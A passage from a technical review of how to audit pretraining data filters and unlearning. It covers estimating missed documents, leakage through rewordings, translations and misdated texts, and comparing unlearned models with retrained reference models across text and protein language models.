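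*TensorBound* (2026), a study of a type of fault in AI software, reports an audit of this kind. Its filter rejected 6,729 records as irrelevant. Two people independently labelled 600 of them without seeing the filter's decisions and found 4 that it should have kept. Scaled up to all the rejected records, this gives about 45 misses, with a 95% interval from 14 to 111. Given the study's 264 confirmed cases, recall was about 85%, but could be from 70% to 95%. The 600 records came in three batches of 200, and one batch contained no misses, so labelling only that batch could have suggested that the filter missed nothing.

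An audit of O'Brien's filter would have been feasible. Llama could have labelled another 75,000 web pages, this time from the documents the filter passed, using about as much computing as it took to label the flagged ones. If it had found no target text, the upper limit on misses would have fallen to about 15,000.

However, a language model can mislabel pages. If it wrongly flagged one harmless page in a thousand, it would produce about 75 false hits, which a person could read through in a day or two. Missed target text would be more serious. If the model recognised only 80% of target documents, the limit would rise to about 19,000, and the true recognition rate might be hard to establish. Llama also selected the terms for the keyword list, so it might miss the same pages as the list. A different model should do the labelling, and people should check some of the pages it labels harmless.

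An audit is also valid only for a filter that was fixed beforehand. If the auditor finds three missed documents and adds their vocabulary to the keyword list, the new list will catch all three, so it has to be scored on a fresh sample. *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, aimed for a list of terms with 100% recall on 230 hand-labelled documents about misaligned AI. Those documents came largely from searching for science-fiction terms and collecting articles from AI safety websites. A perfect score on them would show only that the list met its design goal. Even if they had been a fresh random sample of all such documents, a perfect score would be consistent with a miss rate of 1.3%.

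### Spending labels where misses are likely

Most pages in a random sample of the web will be recipes, football reports and the like. Stratified sampling makes better use of the labels by dividing the documents into groups and sampling some groups more heavily than others. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026), an audit of rooftop solar panel records, describes a stratified sample as the standard remedy for errors in maps. Researchers check the sample against the truth, use the errors to correct the map's totals, and report the uncertainty of the correction.

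For a text filter, a classifier's scores can define the groups. Also running O'Brien's classifier on all the documents that passed would have added about 2.4% to the training compute, by the researchers' own figures and assuming documents of similar length. Scoring a random ten million would take much less compute and would probably be enough. An invented example with 10,000 labels shows what the method can and can't do.

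| Classifier score | Passed documents | Labelled | Target found | Estimated misses | 95% upper limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 1 million | 5,000 | 200 | 40,000 | 45,000 |
| Middle | 24 million | 2,500 | 5 | 48,000 | 101,000 |
| Low | 350 million | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 420,000 |

The filter missed an estimated 88,000 documents. A plain random sample of 10,000 would contain only two or three of them, too few to estimate the total reliably or to learn much about what the missed documents are like. The stratified sample contains 205, and reading those may suggest how to improve the filter.

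The low-scoring group is less reassuring because it received only a quarter of the labels. Even if the labelers find nothing there, the group could still contain up to 420,000 misses, almost four times the limit from a plain sample of 10,000 with no hits. The classifier's low scores are not enough to dismiss this possibility, because the audit is partly meant to test whether those scores are reliable. If the target were chess and the classifier had learned only from English, a Spanish chess manual might well be among the 350 million. A researcher should report the upper limit for the low-scoring group separately, because adding up the estimates hides it.

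### Comparing two filters

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two filters. Suppose filter A catches 9,000 target documents, filter B catches 8,000, and 7,500 of these are the same documents. B caught 7,500 of A's 9,000, or five in six. If B catches five in six of all target documents, its 8,000 imply a total of 9,600:

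$$\hat N = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m} = \frac{9{,}000 \times 8{,}000}{7{,}500} = 9{,}600.$$

Together, the filters caught 9,500 different documents, which leaves about 100 that both missed. Filter A's recall would be about 94%, and the combined recall would be 99%. Getting these numbers doesn't require searching through the hundreds of millions of documents that passed the filters.

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used the method on short texts, searching a sample of 2,000 prediction markets for relevant ones. A keyword search found 49 and a search by meaning found 56, with 30 in common. The estimated total was 91, with an interval from 78 to 104, so the keyword search found just over half of the estimated total. The study uses the estimate to diagnose how the search fails rather than as a reliable count, because the two searches may tend to miss the same markets.

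*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) estimates deaths in Gaza from incomplete lists and sets out four assumptions behind the basic method. The population must not change between the two lists, every member must have the same nonzero chance of appearing on a list, the lists must be independent, and they must contain no mistaken identifications. A fixed corpus satisfies the first assumption, but filters will usually violate the other three.

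False alarms are the easiest of these problems to fix. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that when one list is perfect and the other contains errors, the method's estimate equals the true total divided by the second list's precision. At 44% precision, the estimate would be more than twice the true total. The formula should therefore use only counts of confirmed target documents, or estimates of those counts from labelled samples.

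Shared blind spots push the estimate the other way and are much harder to detect. Suppose both filters recognise only English, and the corpus also contains 2,000 target documents in Spanish. Neither filter catches any of them, so the three counts remain 9,000, 8,000 and 7,500, and the formula still gives 100 misses when the real number is 2,100. The combined recall is 82%, not the estimated 99%, and the error can't be detected from the counts.

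The formula can underestimate the number of missed documents even when the filters catch some of every kind. Suppose that half of 10,000 target documents are full of jargon, and each filter catches 95% of them. The other half are vaguely worded, and each filter catches 30%. Even if the filters make their mistakes independently within each half, the formula gives about 330 documents missed by both, while the true number is about 2,460. Documents that are hard for one filter are also hard for the other, so the catches overlap more than they would by chance, which lowers the formula's estimate of the total.

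One can allow for this by stating how strong the dependence might be. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) does so with an odds ratio $\theta$, which compares the odds that B catches a document A has caught with the odds that B catches one A has missed. Independence means $\theta = 1$. If $z$ is the number that both filters miss, and the filters catch 1,500 and 500 documents that the other does not, then

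$$z = \theta \times \frac{1{,}500 \times 500}{7{,}500} = 100\,\theta.$$

A researcher who believes that $\theta$ lies between 1 and 10 can report between 100 and 1,000 misses. The Spanish documents would require $\theta = 21$. The counts can't determine $\theta$, so its range is a judgement, but one that readers can see and dispute.

The choice of the second filter matters more than the formula. *DEMUN* (2026), which searches millions of scanned pages for printed music, proposes retraining its filter from a different random starting point and counting how many known pages of music the new version misses. *DEMUN* says that this measures only the non-systematic part of the misses. Both versions learn from the same examples, so they will tend to miss the same kinds of pages. O'Brien's keyword list and classifier are not very independent either, because the classifier was trained partly on pages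 that matched the list.

A better second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on the words in the documents, such as university reading lists or the links on a specialist society's website. The auditor can look these pages up in the corpus and see how many the filter removed. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) did this in a real pipeline with pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps web crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense. Of 36 such pages in two of the web crawls behind FineWeb, one had survived among more than 443 million documents. That pipeline filters for quality, but the same method would work for a subject filter. If a subject filter removed all of 300 known target pages, its miss rate would be at most about 1%, at least for the sort of page found on reading lists.

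## Checking for rewordings, translations and fragments that pass the filter

A random audit can estimate how many target documents a filter missed, but it will rarely find uncommon kinds of missed text, such as a translated manual or a two-line quotation in a long book. Each kind needs its own search. Such text can matter a good deal, as researchers found when they deleted known passages from a corpus, trained a model on the rest and tested whether it could still recite them.

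### Deleting a passage and training again

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained four models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model reproduced those next 25 tokens for 151,598 documents.

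Next the researchers deleted these 50-token sequences from the corpus. They slid a 50-token window along the text and deleted its contents whenever the window shared an n-gram (a run of $n$ consecutive tokens) with any of the sequences. At $n = 50$ this removes only exact copies, while at $n = 5$ it removes any window with five matching tokens in a row. They then trained a new model of the same size on the remaining text and repeated the test.

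| Parameters | Sequences completed at first | Still completed, $n=50$ | $n=20$ | $n=10$ | $n=5$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 304 million | 76,648 | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 774 million | 116,270 | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 151,598 | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 175,813 | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

After the removal of every exact copy, the new 1.6-billion-parameter model could still reproduce about 60,700 of the sequences. Stricter matching helped, but the last step, from $n = 10$ to $n = 5$, increased the deleted share of the corpus from 1.6% to 31%, because ordinary prose is full of common five-token phrases. Losing that much training text would make the model a poor reference.

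One of the two causes Liu and colleagues found was near-copies with shorter overlaps. The opening of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution survived the exact filter because other pages quoted it with a few words missing, or with "wherein" split in two. Many other survivors came from templates, such as a genealogy site that prints the same paragraph for every surname. The researchers picked a few survivors at random, ran a compute-heavy search of the corpus, and found near-copies of every one.

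The other cause was predictable text, which made up most of what survived the strictest filter. Examples include the ten times table, the letters of an alphabetical index and a run of calendar dates. A model can continue these without having seen a copy, so they aren't leakage. The researchers found no case of a model recreating a distinctive passage without a pattern or a similar text to draw on.

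Liu and colleagues note that retraining without the forget set is the accepted ideal for unlearning, yet their retrained models could still produce text from that set. Their percentages don't apply to a subject filter, since reciting 50 tokens is different from knowing virology. But the result is a reason not to assume that text is gone once an exact search no longer finds it.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-copy version as one of ten experiments that shared a single training run. They removed 1,000 memorised sequences from the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. The model still completed 74.4% of them according to the main text, or "above 60%" according to the appendix. Both figures are well above 40%, perhaps because many of the memorised sequences were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist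 online in many slightly different versions. Bordt and Pawelczyk did not try shorter n-grams.

A model can also reconstruct a text from many damaged copies. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took texts of about 250 tokens that were too recent to be in existing models' training data, such as a blog post about a quantum chip. They made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each and fine-tuned models on them. Even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce a text after fine-tuning only on versions with about half the tokens replaced by random ones, because different tokens survived in different versions. Models could generally still recite a text when its letters were randomly switched between upper and lower case. Cutting the text into 25-token pieces surrounded by random tokens mostly prevented recitation.

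This makes badly scanned text more worrying. A model might learn little from one garbled chess newsletter, but if a corpus holds several scans of the same page, each with different errors, a keyword filter could miss them all while the model learns the page from the scans together. The effect would probably be weaker than in the experiment, which used far more copies of one text than a corpus normally contains.

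### Rewordings

Most research on reworded text concerns decontamination, the removal of test questions from training data so that a model's scores remain fair. Developers usually do this by n-gram matching. For example, the developers of K2-Horizon, a family of open models, removed documents that shared a run of eight tokens with questions from 18 benchmarks (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). They acknowledge that this method misses paraphrased or translated questions.

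In 2023, Yang and others fine-tuned models on reworded test questions. The rewordings got past standard decontamination, and training on them raised the models' scores on those questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues measured how common such rewordings are in real training data. They searched about 260 gigabytes of training data from Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish what they train it on. This covered 1% of its pretraining text and all the datasets for its later training.

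They looked for semantic duplicates, which they define as training examples that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model enough to solve it. They found at least one for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. They then checked what share of the duplicates the usual methods would have removed.

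| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 13-token overlap, as used for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| 50-character match, as used for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

A biology filter might not do this badly. MBPP includes tasks such as flattening a nested list, which thousands of programmers have coded in their own way, and the definition of a duplicate also covers more general versions of a task. Rewordings of a technical text usually keep enough of its terms for a keyword list to catch them, though some explanations for lay readers don't.

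Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, in one of Olmo 3's later training datasets. The copies were there despite a decontamination procedure by the developers, who have since fixed the error. Before looking for rewordings, it is therefore worth confirming that the ordinary filter ran on every dataset and caught what it should have.

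To measure how duplicates affect scores, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of a test's questions and then evaluated it on both halves. On MuSR, a reasoning test, accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% with reworded copies, almost as much as with exact ones. Accuracy rose equally on the half the model had not trained on. Training on text that was only similar in topic made little difference. On MBPP the gain was smaller, about seven to nine points. On ZebraLogic, reworded copies hardly helped, and one heavily altered version lowered accuracy by more than eight points.

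They then tested a more realistic rate of duplication. They estimated that, for any given MBPP question, about 4 in 10,000 examples in the Olmo 3 data were duplicates. To match that rate for each question, they replaced 500 of 10,000 training examples with four rewordings of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the test than versions trained without the rewordings. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean version got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

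Reworded test questions are a particular danger for a reference model because a small number could raise its score across a whole test while adding little to its knowledge of the subject. In the MuSR experiment with Olmo 3, accuracy on a related test did not rise, but the comparison is weak because the model was close to guessing on that test. A search for missed text should cover both the subject matter and the questions that researchers will later put to the reference model.

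### Translations and stray phrases

*MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training corpus machine-translated into 36 languages, warns that translated test questions can evade overlap checks and still inflate scores. The corpus's developers removed matches of 8 to 13 tokens from their data. To check that any remaining contamination did no harm, they trained small models on part of the source text with and without this removal. A comparison like this can measure the effect of the questions that the matching found, but not of the rewordings or translations that it missed, because those are in both training sets.

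GPT-2 learned basic French from stray phrases inside English documents. In an example from Rathi and Radford, the speaker says in English that he is not the cleverest man in the world, then introduces a phrase as French: "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". To predict the French words well, the model has to use the English before them, which identifies the language and gives a clue to the meaning. Training on many such sentences strengthens the links between English phrases and French ones. A filter that checks the language of whole documents would keep these pages because almost every word on them is English.

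Measurements of stray foreign text are scarce, but one exists for a Polish corpus. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) collected about 3.1 billion words published from 1800 to 1918. Documents from the Internet Archive had to pass several language checks, including minimum rates of common Polish words and of letters with Polish accents. Kocur kept the minimum for common words at 3% because raising it to 5% would have discarded 373 files, including a major nineteenth-century encyclopedia. Literary works from a curated online library were exempt from the checks. Kocur later read the library's records for these 2,714 documents and found that 141 (about 5%) were in German, Lithuanian, Ukrainian, English or French. This count covers only whole documents, so it leaves out foreign quotations inside Polish books.

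A keyword list written only in English is largely blind to this text. Let $f$ be the share of target documents in other languages, $R_E$ the list's recall on English documents and $R_O$ its recall on the others. Its overall recall is

$$R = (1-f)\,R_E + f\,R_O.$$

Suppose 2% of the target documents are in other languages, and the list catches 98% of the English ones but only 10% of the rest. Overall recall is then about 96.2%, so the list misses about 3.8% of the target documents, almost twice the 2% it would miss if they were all in English. Nearly half of the missed documents are in other languages. $R_O$ depends on the subject. Latin species names and international abbreviations look the same in many languages, so an English biology list would probably catch more pages in other languages than an English chess list.

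### Later facts in old books

Some researchers train models only on text from before a certain year, usually to study history or to test whether a model can predict events. The target knowledge is then everything that happened afterwards. Such models are useful for studying leakage because a dated fact is easy to recognise. If a model with a 1913 cutoff describes the Civil Rights Act of 1964, later text has probably leaked into its training data.

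One such model is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) explain in *Introducing talkie* that later facts can get in through misdated modern documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes added to old ones. They filtered the corpus with a classifier based on anachronistic n-grams, but information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal still reached an earlier, smaller version of the model. Some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany reached the final version.

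Levine and colleagues also describe leakage that no filter on the original books could catch. Transcriptions of old scans contain many errors. The newest transcription software makes fewer because it uses a language model, but they found that it tends to invent text containing modern facts, which then enters the corpus as though it were part of the book. Using a language model to clean or rewrite a filtered corpus carries the same risk, so the builder has to run the filter again afterwards.

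Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters that trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. They tested it and several similar models on 2,344 historical events from Wikipedia timelines. One measure was surprise, in bits per byte:

$$\mathrm{BPB}(x) = \frac{-\log_2 p(x)}{\text{length of } x \text{ in bytes}},$$

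where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to a description of the event and its year. The basic version of TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 before its cutoff and 1.60 after it. A rise like this is good evidence that most later knowledge is missing, but an average can easily hide a few leaked facts. If ten events out of 1,168 fell from 1.6 to 1.2, the average would change by only 0.003.

For that reason, Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. An answer met the strict criterion if it gave the right year and added correct information that was not in the question. The relaxed criterion required only the correct additional information.

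| Model | Before the cutoff, strict | Before, relaxed | After the cutoff, strict | After, relaxed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TypewriterLM, basic | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, best at following instructions by strict recall | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| talkie, trained to follow instructions | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The basic version's 0.0% means little, since the model could properly recall fewer than 1% of the events it was supposed to know about. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the test can reveal leakage only in a model that can recall permitted events. Talkie's 0.0% is more instructive. The model recalled over a third of the earlier events but, under the strict criterion, none of the 1,025 later ones, even though its developers had already found that it knew about the aftermath of the Second World War. Asking about a thousand events in one way evidently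 isn't enough to rule out leakage.

The researchers traced two leaked answers to probable sources. A library catalogue may date journals and other serials by the year the series began, so a filter that relies on this date will keep every later volume. A series on American mineral resources, begun in 1882, contained a passage about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, and the journal of the House of Representatives, begun in 1789, mentioned the Civil Rights Act. The Czechoslovak match is imperfect, as the model gave the date as 27 November and the passage gives 18 October. A third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919, remains untraced.

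Kocur did most of the checking before training. One search looked for words such as "gestapo", for publishers' notices and ISBNs, and for years after 1918 in Polish date phrases. Its false alarms included a loan from 1908 due by 1968 and a scanning error that had turned 1289 into 1989. After reading the matches in context, Kocur deleted more terms from the list than were added.

A word list cannot find a modern book that contains no modern words, so Kocur also checked where 3,978 of the documents had come from. Thirteen were scans from a lending collection of modern editions still in copyright, and another 27 were user uploads with no statement of rights. The date field had flagged none of the 40. Kocur excluded the scans and kept the uploads, which had passed every text search.

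Translations also let later text into this corpus. The literary library classifies a work by the period of the original, so a translation from the 1930s can appear under the nineteenth century. After training, Kocur found 90 documents that were certainly too late, making up 0.04% of the corpus's bytes. Including every doubtful case raises the total to 1,116 documents and 0.38%. In a corpus of 6.7 billion tokens, that is between about 2.7 million and 26 million tokens of later text, though this text may still be mostly about earlier times.

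An auditor should search the uncleaned text, then apply the results to the cleaned version. In this case, a cleaning program had deleted lines with too few alphabetic words before the audit, to get rid of tables and failed scans. Those lines contained 47% of all the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029. Deleting them may have removed some leakage, but it also removed clues that could have exposed a modern document.

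### A procedure for checking

Each of these kinds of missed text calls for a somewhat different search. Embedding similarity is the best starting point for rewordings. An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. For two lists $u$ and $v$, the usual measure of similarity is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

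The auditor collects examples of target text, including plain-language explanations and the questions from any test to be run on the reference model. The program then finds the passages in the kept text that are most similar to each example, and a language model or a person judges whether they contain target knowledge. Spiesberger and colleagues took about two days to embed their 260-gigabyte corpus on eight high-end processors, so an auditor may have to sample a much larger corpus.

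Similarity scores alone don't identify duplicates, so the pairs still have to be judged. In the programming data, 60% to 85% of the pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates, and the share fell towards zero at lower similarities. Checking only the closest match would also miss many duplicates. That match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, but 75.9% had a duplicate among the closest 100 matches in one of the datasets. The language model that judged the pairs also made mistakes. It missed 30% of the CodeForces duplicates, and 17% of the MBPP ones, in which the two tasks overlapped without being equivalent.

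For other languages, the keyword list needs translating, preferably by people who know the subject. A literal translation causes false alarms. In Spanish, for example, the rook and the knight are called *torre* and *caballo*, which are also the everyday words for tower and horse. Requiring two different terms close together would remove many of these false alarms. In languages with many word endings, the list should contain stems, as Kocur's Polish list does, or it will miss most forms of each word. Running a language detector on passages can show which languages are common enough to justify a translated list. If the reference model only needs to work in English, removing every passage in another language may be simpler, though English sentences with short foreign quotations would remain.

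The search should also score passages separately, as O'Brien and colleagues' classifier does with chunks of long documents. Windows of a few hundred tokens, much shorter than those chunks, would make a brief target passage stand out more. The windows should overlap so that a passage split by one appears whole in another. The documents that the keyword filter kept even though they contained one listed term are a sensible place to start.

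Finally, the auditor can search for particular facts, by listing a few hundred that the filter should have removed and, for each, the words that almost any statement of it would need. A search for "bishop" within twenty words of "diagonal" or "diagonally" would find many explanations of how the piece moves, even on pages that never mention chess. Short n-grams are useful here, because an auditor who reads the matches before deleting anything can tolerate many false ones. When a trained model correctly states a fact that the filter should have removed, the auditor can search the corpus for that fact, as Luo and colleagues did, and may find a whole class of documents that the filter wrongly let through.

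## Separating missed text from knowledge the model can infer

A search of the corpus won't always find a source for a correct answer, because the model may have guessed it from a pattern or worked it out from permitted text. The ideal reference model would do the same. To measure how often this happens, researchers need to know the exact forget set, so that they can rule out missed text as the explanation.

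### Right answers about people who don't exist

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini et al., 2024), is such a case. GPT-4 wrote its 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune one model on all the authors and another, the retain model, on all but a chosen few. The retain model starts as an ordinary pretrained model, so it isn't a reference trained from scratch. But the removed authors are fictional, so its pretraining data can't have included information about them.

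*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a retain model with 8 billion parameters on 400 questions about 20 removed authors. GPT-4o judged the answers and was supposed to count one as a leak only if it matched specific information in the correct answer that a model could not plausibly have guessed. It counted leaks on 95 of the 400 questions (23.75%).

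One question asked whether an author had ever written outside her usual genre, and the model correctly replied that she had occasionally written historical fiction. It also correctly said that nobody had adapted another author's books for the screen. When asked how Baku had inspired a novelist from there, it mentioned the city's rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere, which is close to the expected answer.

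All 95 answers were guesses of some kind, so the judge was wrong each time it decided that a model could not have guessed. Some of the questions also hint at their answers. For example, a question about an author's other genres usually implies that there are some. The 23.75% therefore reflects both informed guessing and the judge's tendency to report leaks too readily.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the removed profiles resemble the kept ones, so a model that has learned the patterns in the kept profiles can predict answers about the removed ones. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found strong patterns of this kind when they used GPT-4 to invent professors for a similar benchmark. A disproportionate number of the professors were Canadian, and nearly 40% had graduated in 2010, so a model that always gave 2010 as the graduation year would have been right about two in five of them without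 having read about any. The web is much less uniform, so the TOFU figure doesn't transfer to a reference model trained on web pages.

The retain model's score changes how the other results should be interpreted. Kim and colleagues also asked indirect questions, which describe the author in general terms rather than by name. RMU is an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal representations of the target. Kim and colleagues' own system, CURE, checks the original model's draft answers against a stored list of facts to hide, then rewrites any answers that match.

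| Model | Leaks on direct questions | Leaks on indirect questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original, trained on all authors | 98.25% | 15.60% |
| Retain model | 23.75% | 3.60% |
| After RMU | 4.00% | 14.55% |
| With CURE | 2.25% | 4.80% |

On direct questions, the model seems to have less knowledge of the authors after RMU than a reference model that was never trained on them. On indirect questions, it reveals about as much as it did before RMU, so most of the knowledge is probably still there. A score below the reference model's is a reason to ask the questions in another way.

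### A fact pieced together from many hints

The retain model could rely on general patterns. A model can also infer a specific fact that no document states, if enough documents contain evidence of it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether this ability could defeat the removal of dangerous facts from training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, they call it inductive out-of-context reasoning, "out of context" because the evidence appears only in training and never in the prompt.

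In their best-known experiment, the researchers gave five large cities, including Paris and Tokyo, meaningless labels such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a known place. They added noise to the distances and used only places at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single statement would identify the city. Then they asked the model which city each label stood for, without giving it examples in the prompt or letting it write out its reasoning.

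On average, ten fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models named the correct city 56% of the time. Guessing among the five cities would be right 20% of the time. The models also assigned 57% probability to the correct local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries. To do this, a model has to combine the hidden location with what it learned about that country's cooking before fine-tuning.

The other four tasks gave mixed results:

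- **Coins.** Models saw single coin flips and had to learn each coin's bias. Telling a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance takes at least 122 flips at 90% confidence. The probabilities that the models gave were not very accurate, but they were enough to sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models by the coin they had trained on.
- **Functions.** After training on separate inputs and outputs, models could write down most of the simple functions, such as adding 14, but struggled with more complex ones.
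- **Hidden bits.** Models assigned 80% probability to the correct values of hidden variables that were each 0 or 1, where guessing gives 50%.
- **Unnamed mixtures.** When the data came from two functions and neither had a name, models identified the pair more often than chance would predict, but still did badly.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. On three of them it was no better at the training task, so learning the data more accurately doesn't fully explain the improvement. This is weak evidence about size alone, because the two models may also differ in design and fine-tuning method. Still, it's a good reason to compare an unlearned model only with a reference of about the same size and ability, since a small reference may miss inferences that a large model would make even if it were trained without the removed text.

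*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes two earlier results. In 2023, researchers fine-tuned a model on statements that a fictional chatbot speaks German, and the model then replied in German when prompted as that chatbot. In later work, models trained on consistently risky choices could describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) distinguishes this kind of induction, which finds a common pattern in many observations, from abduction, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to explain new examples.

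These experiments make inference easier than a web corpus does, because they provide thousands of statements on one subject, in much the same format and with the same label. A filter is likely to leave behind far less concentrated clues. Treutlein and colleagues accept this, though they note that the variety of real training data might also help models make inferences. In 2024 they thought models of the time probably could not make the much more complex inferences that matter for safety. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can learn to chain facts together without writing out the steps, "but only if they have lots of training data", in the words of its full title. For example, a model might work out who taught A's father from one statement that names the father and another that names his teacher.

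A reference model that can reason in writing before it answers may infer more than these tests suggest, because it could recall several permitted facts and combine them. The reference and the unlearned model should therefore have the same opportunity to reason in writing.

### Facts that several documents state

A kept document sometimes states the same fact as a removed one, so the model doesn't need to infer it. The DUSK benchmark, by Jeung and colleagues, separates these shared facts from those that appear only in the removed document. It consists of five documents about 120 invented professors, with each document written in a different style, such as an interview, a feature story or a list. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and the other 60 appear in only one each, 12 per document.

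One of the five documents is the forget set. The researchers fine-tuned one 8-billion-parameter model on all five documents and another on the other four. They scored the word overlap between each model's answers and the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 100. To reduce lucky guesses, they had adjusted their instructions to GPT-4 over four rounds until nationalities, graduation years and other details were more evenly spread.

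The retrained model scored 5.2 on facts found only in the removed document, compared with 83.8 for the model trained on everything. On facts that also appeared in the four kept documents, the scores were 98.3 and 98.6, so deleting one of five versions of a fact made almost no difference. The 98.3 is a fault only if the goal was to remove the facts themselves, in which case the four kept documents contain text that should have been removed.

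A single combined test can give a badly misleading score. Suppose a tester draws questions evenly from the removed document, which covers 60 shared professors and 12 unique ones. The last column below gives the expected score on that test.

| Model | Facts only in the removed document | Shared facts | Combined test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained on everything | 83.8 | 98.6 | 96.1 |
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 82.8 |
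| Unlearned with RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 70.9 |
| Unlearned with gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 46.3 |
| Unlearned with task arithmetic | 27.5 | 33.5 | 32.5 |

By these scores, all nine methods in the study kept at least four times as much of the knowledge that should have been removed as the retrained model did. They would still score below the retrained model on the combined test, and so appear to have forgotten more, because they had also damaged the shared knowledge.

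### What filtered biology models can still predict

Models trained on biological sequences are a parallel case, but their training data has much cleaner labels. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain, much as a text model predicts words. Databases record which organism a protein comes from, so a developer can look up which proteins are viral and remove them.

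In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models of the ESM-2 design from scratch, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from virus families that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the data. A wider filter removed all viral proteins, or 0.88% of the data. The widest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resembled a viral one, for a total of 4.77%.

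Comparing the two widest filters shows how much the models had learned about viruses from non-viral relatives. The figures below are increases in prediction error on viral proteins, measured in nats (a logarithmic unit).

| Parameters | Increase from removing viral proteins | Further increase from removing relatives |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.0121 |
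| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.0362 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.0855 |

The relatives made no detectable difference in the two smallest models but accounted for a third of the total effect in the largest. Larger models evidently gained more from the related sequences, which fits the pattern in the GPT experiments. A few of those relatives may be missed viral data, though, because animal and plant genomes contain sequences that viruses left there long ago, and a database can list these under the host.

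Filtered models also improved with size at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The researchers compared the models' rankings of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for the model trained without viral proteins. About 36% of the improvement came without any viral training data. The two models improved equally on non-viral proteins.

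So a larger reference model can predict the target better than a smaller one and yet fall further behind an unfiltered model of its own size. Making the filter stricter had a fairly modest effect. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many proteins increased the prediction error added by filtering from 0.102 to 0.161 nats, a factor of about 1.6. The narrower filters mostly affected the virus families they removed and had little effect on others, which suggests that knowledge of one family does not carry over easily to another.

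Filtered and unfiltered models can score similarly because the unfiltered model knew little to begin with, not because the filtered model inferred what was removed. Filtering did most of its damage in the virus family that the unfiltered models predicted best, and almost none in some other families. The study trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes may be due to chance.

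A model may contain more information than its direct predictions show. A linear probe tests for this by fitting a simple formula to predict some property from the model's internal activity. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) probed Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from its training data. The model's direct predictions of mutation effects in human viruses had a correlation of only 0.034 with laboratory results. The probe reached about 0.16, comparable to the result for an unfiltered protein model. The researchers conclude that Evo 2's internal representations already held relevant knowledge.

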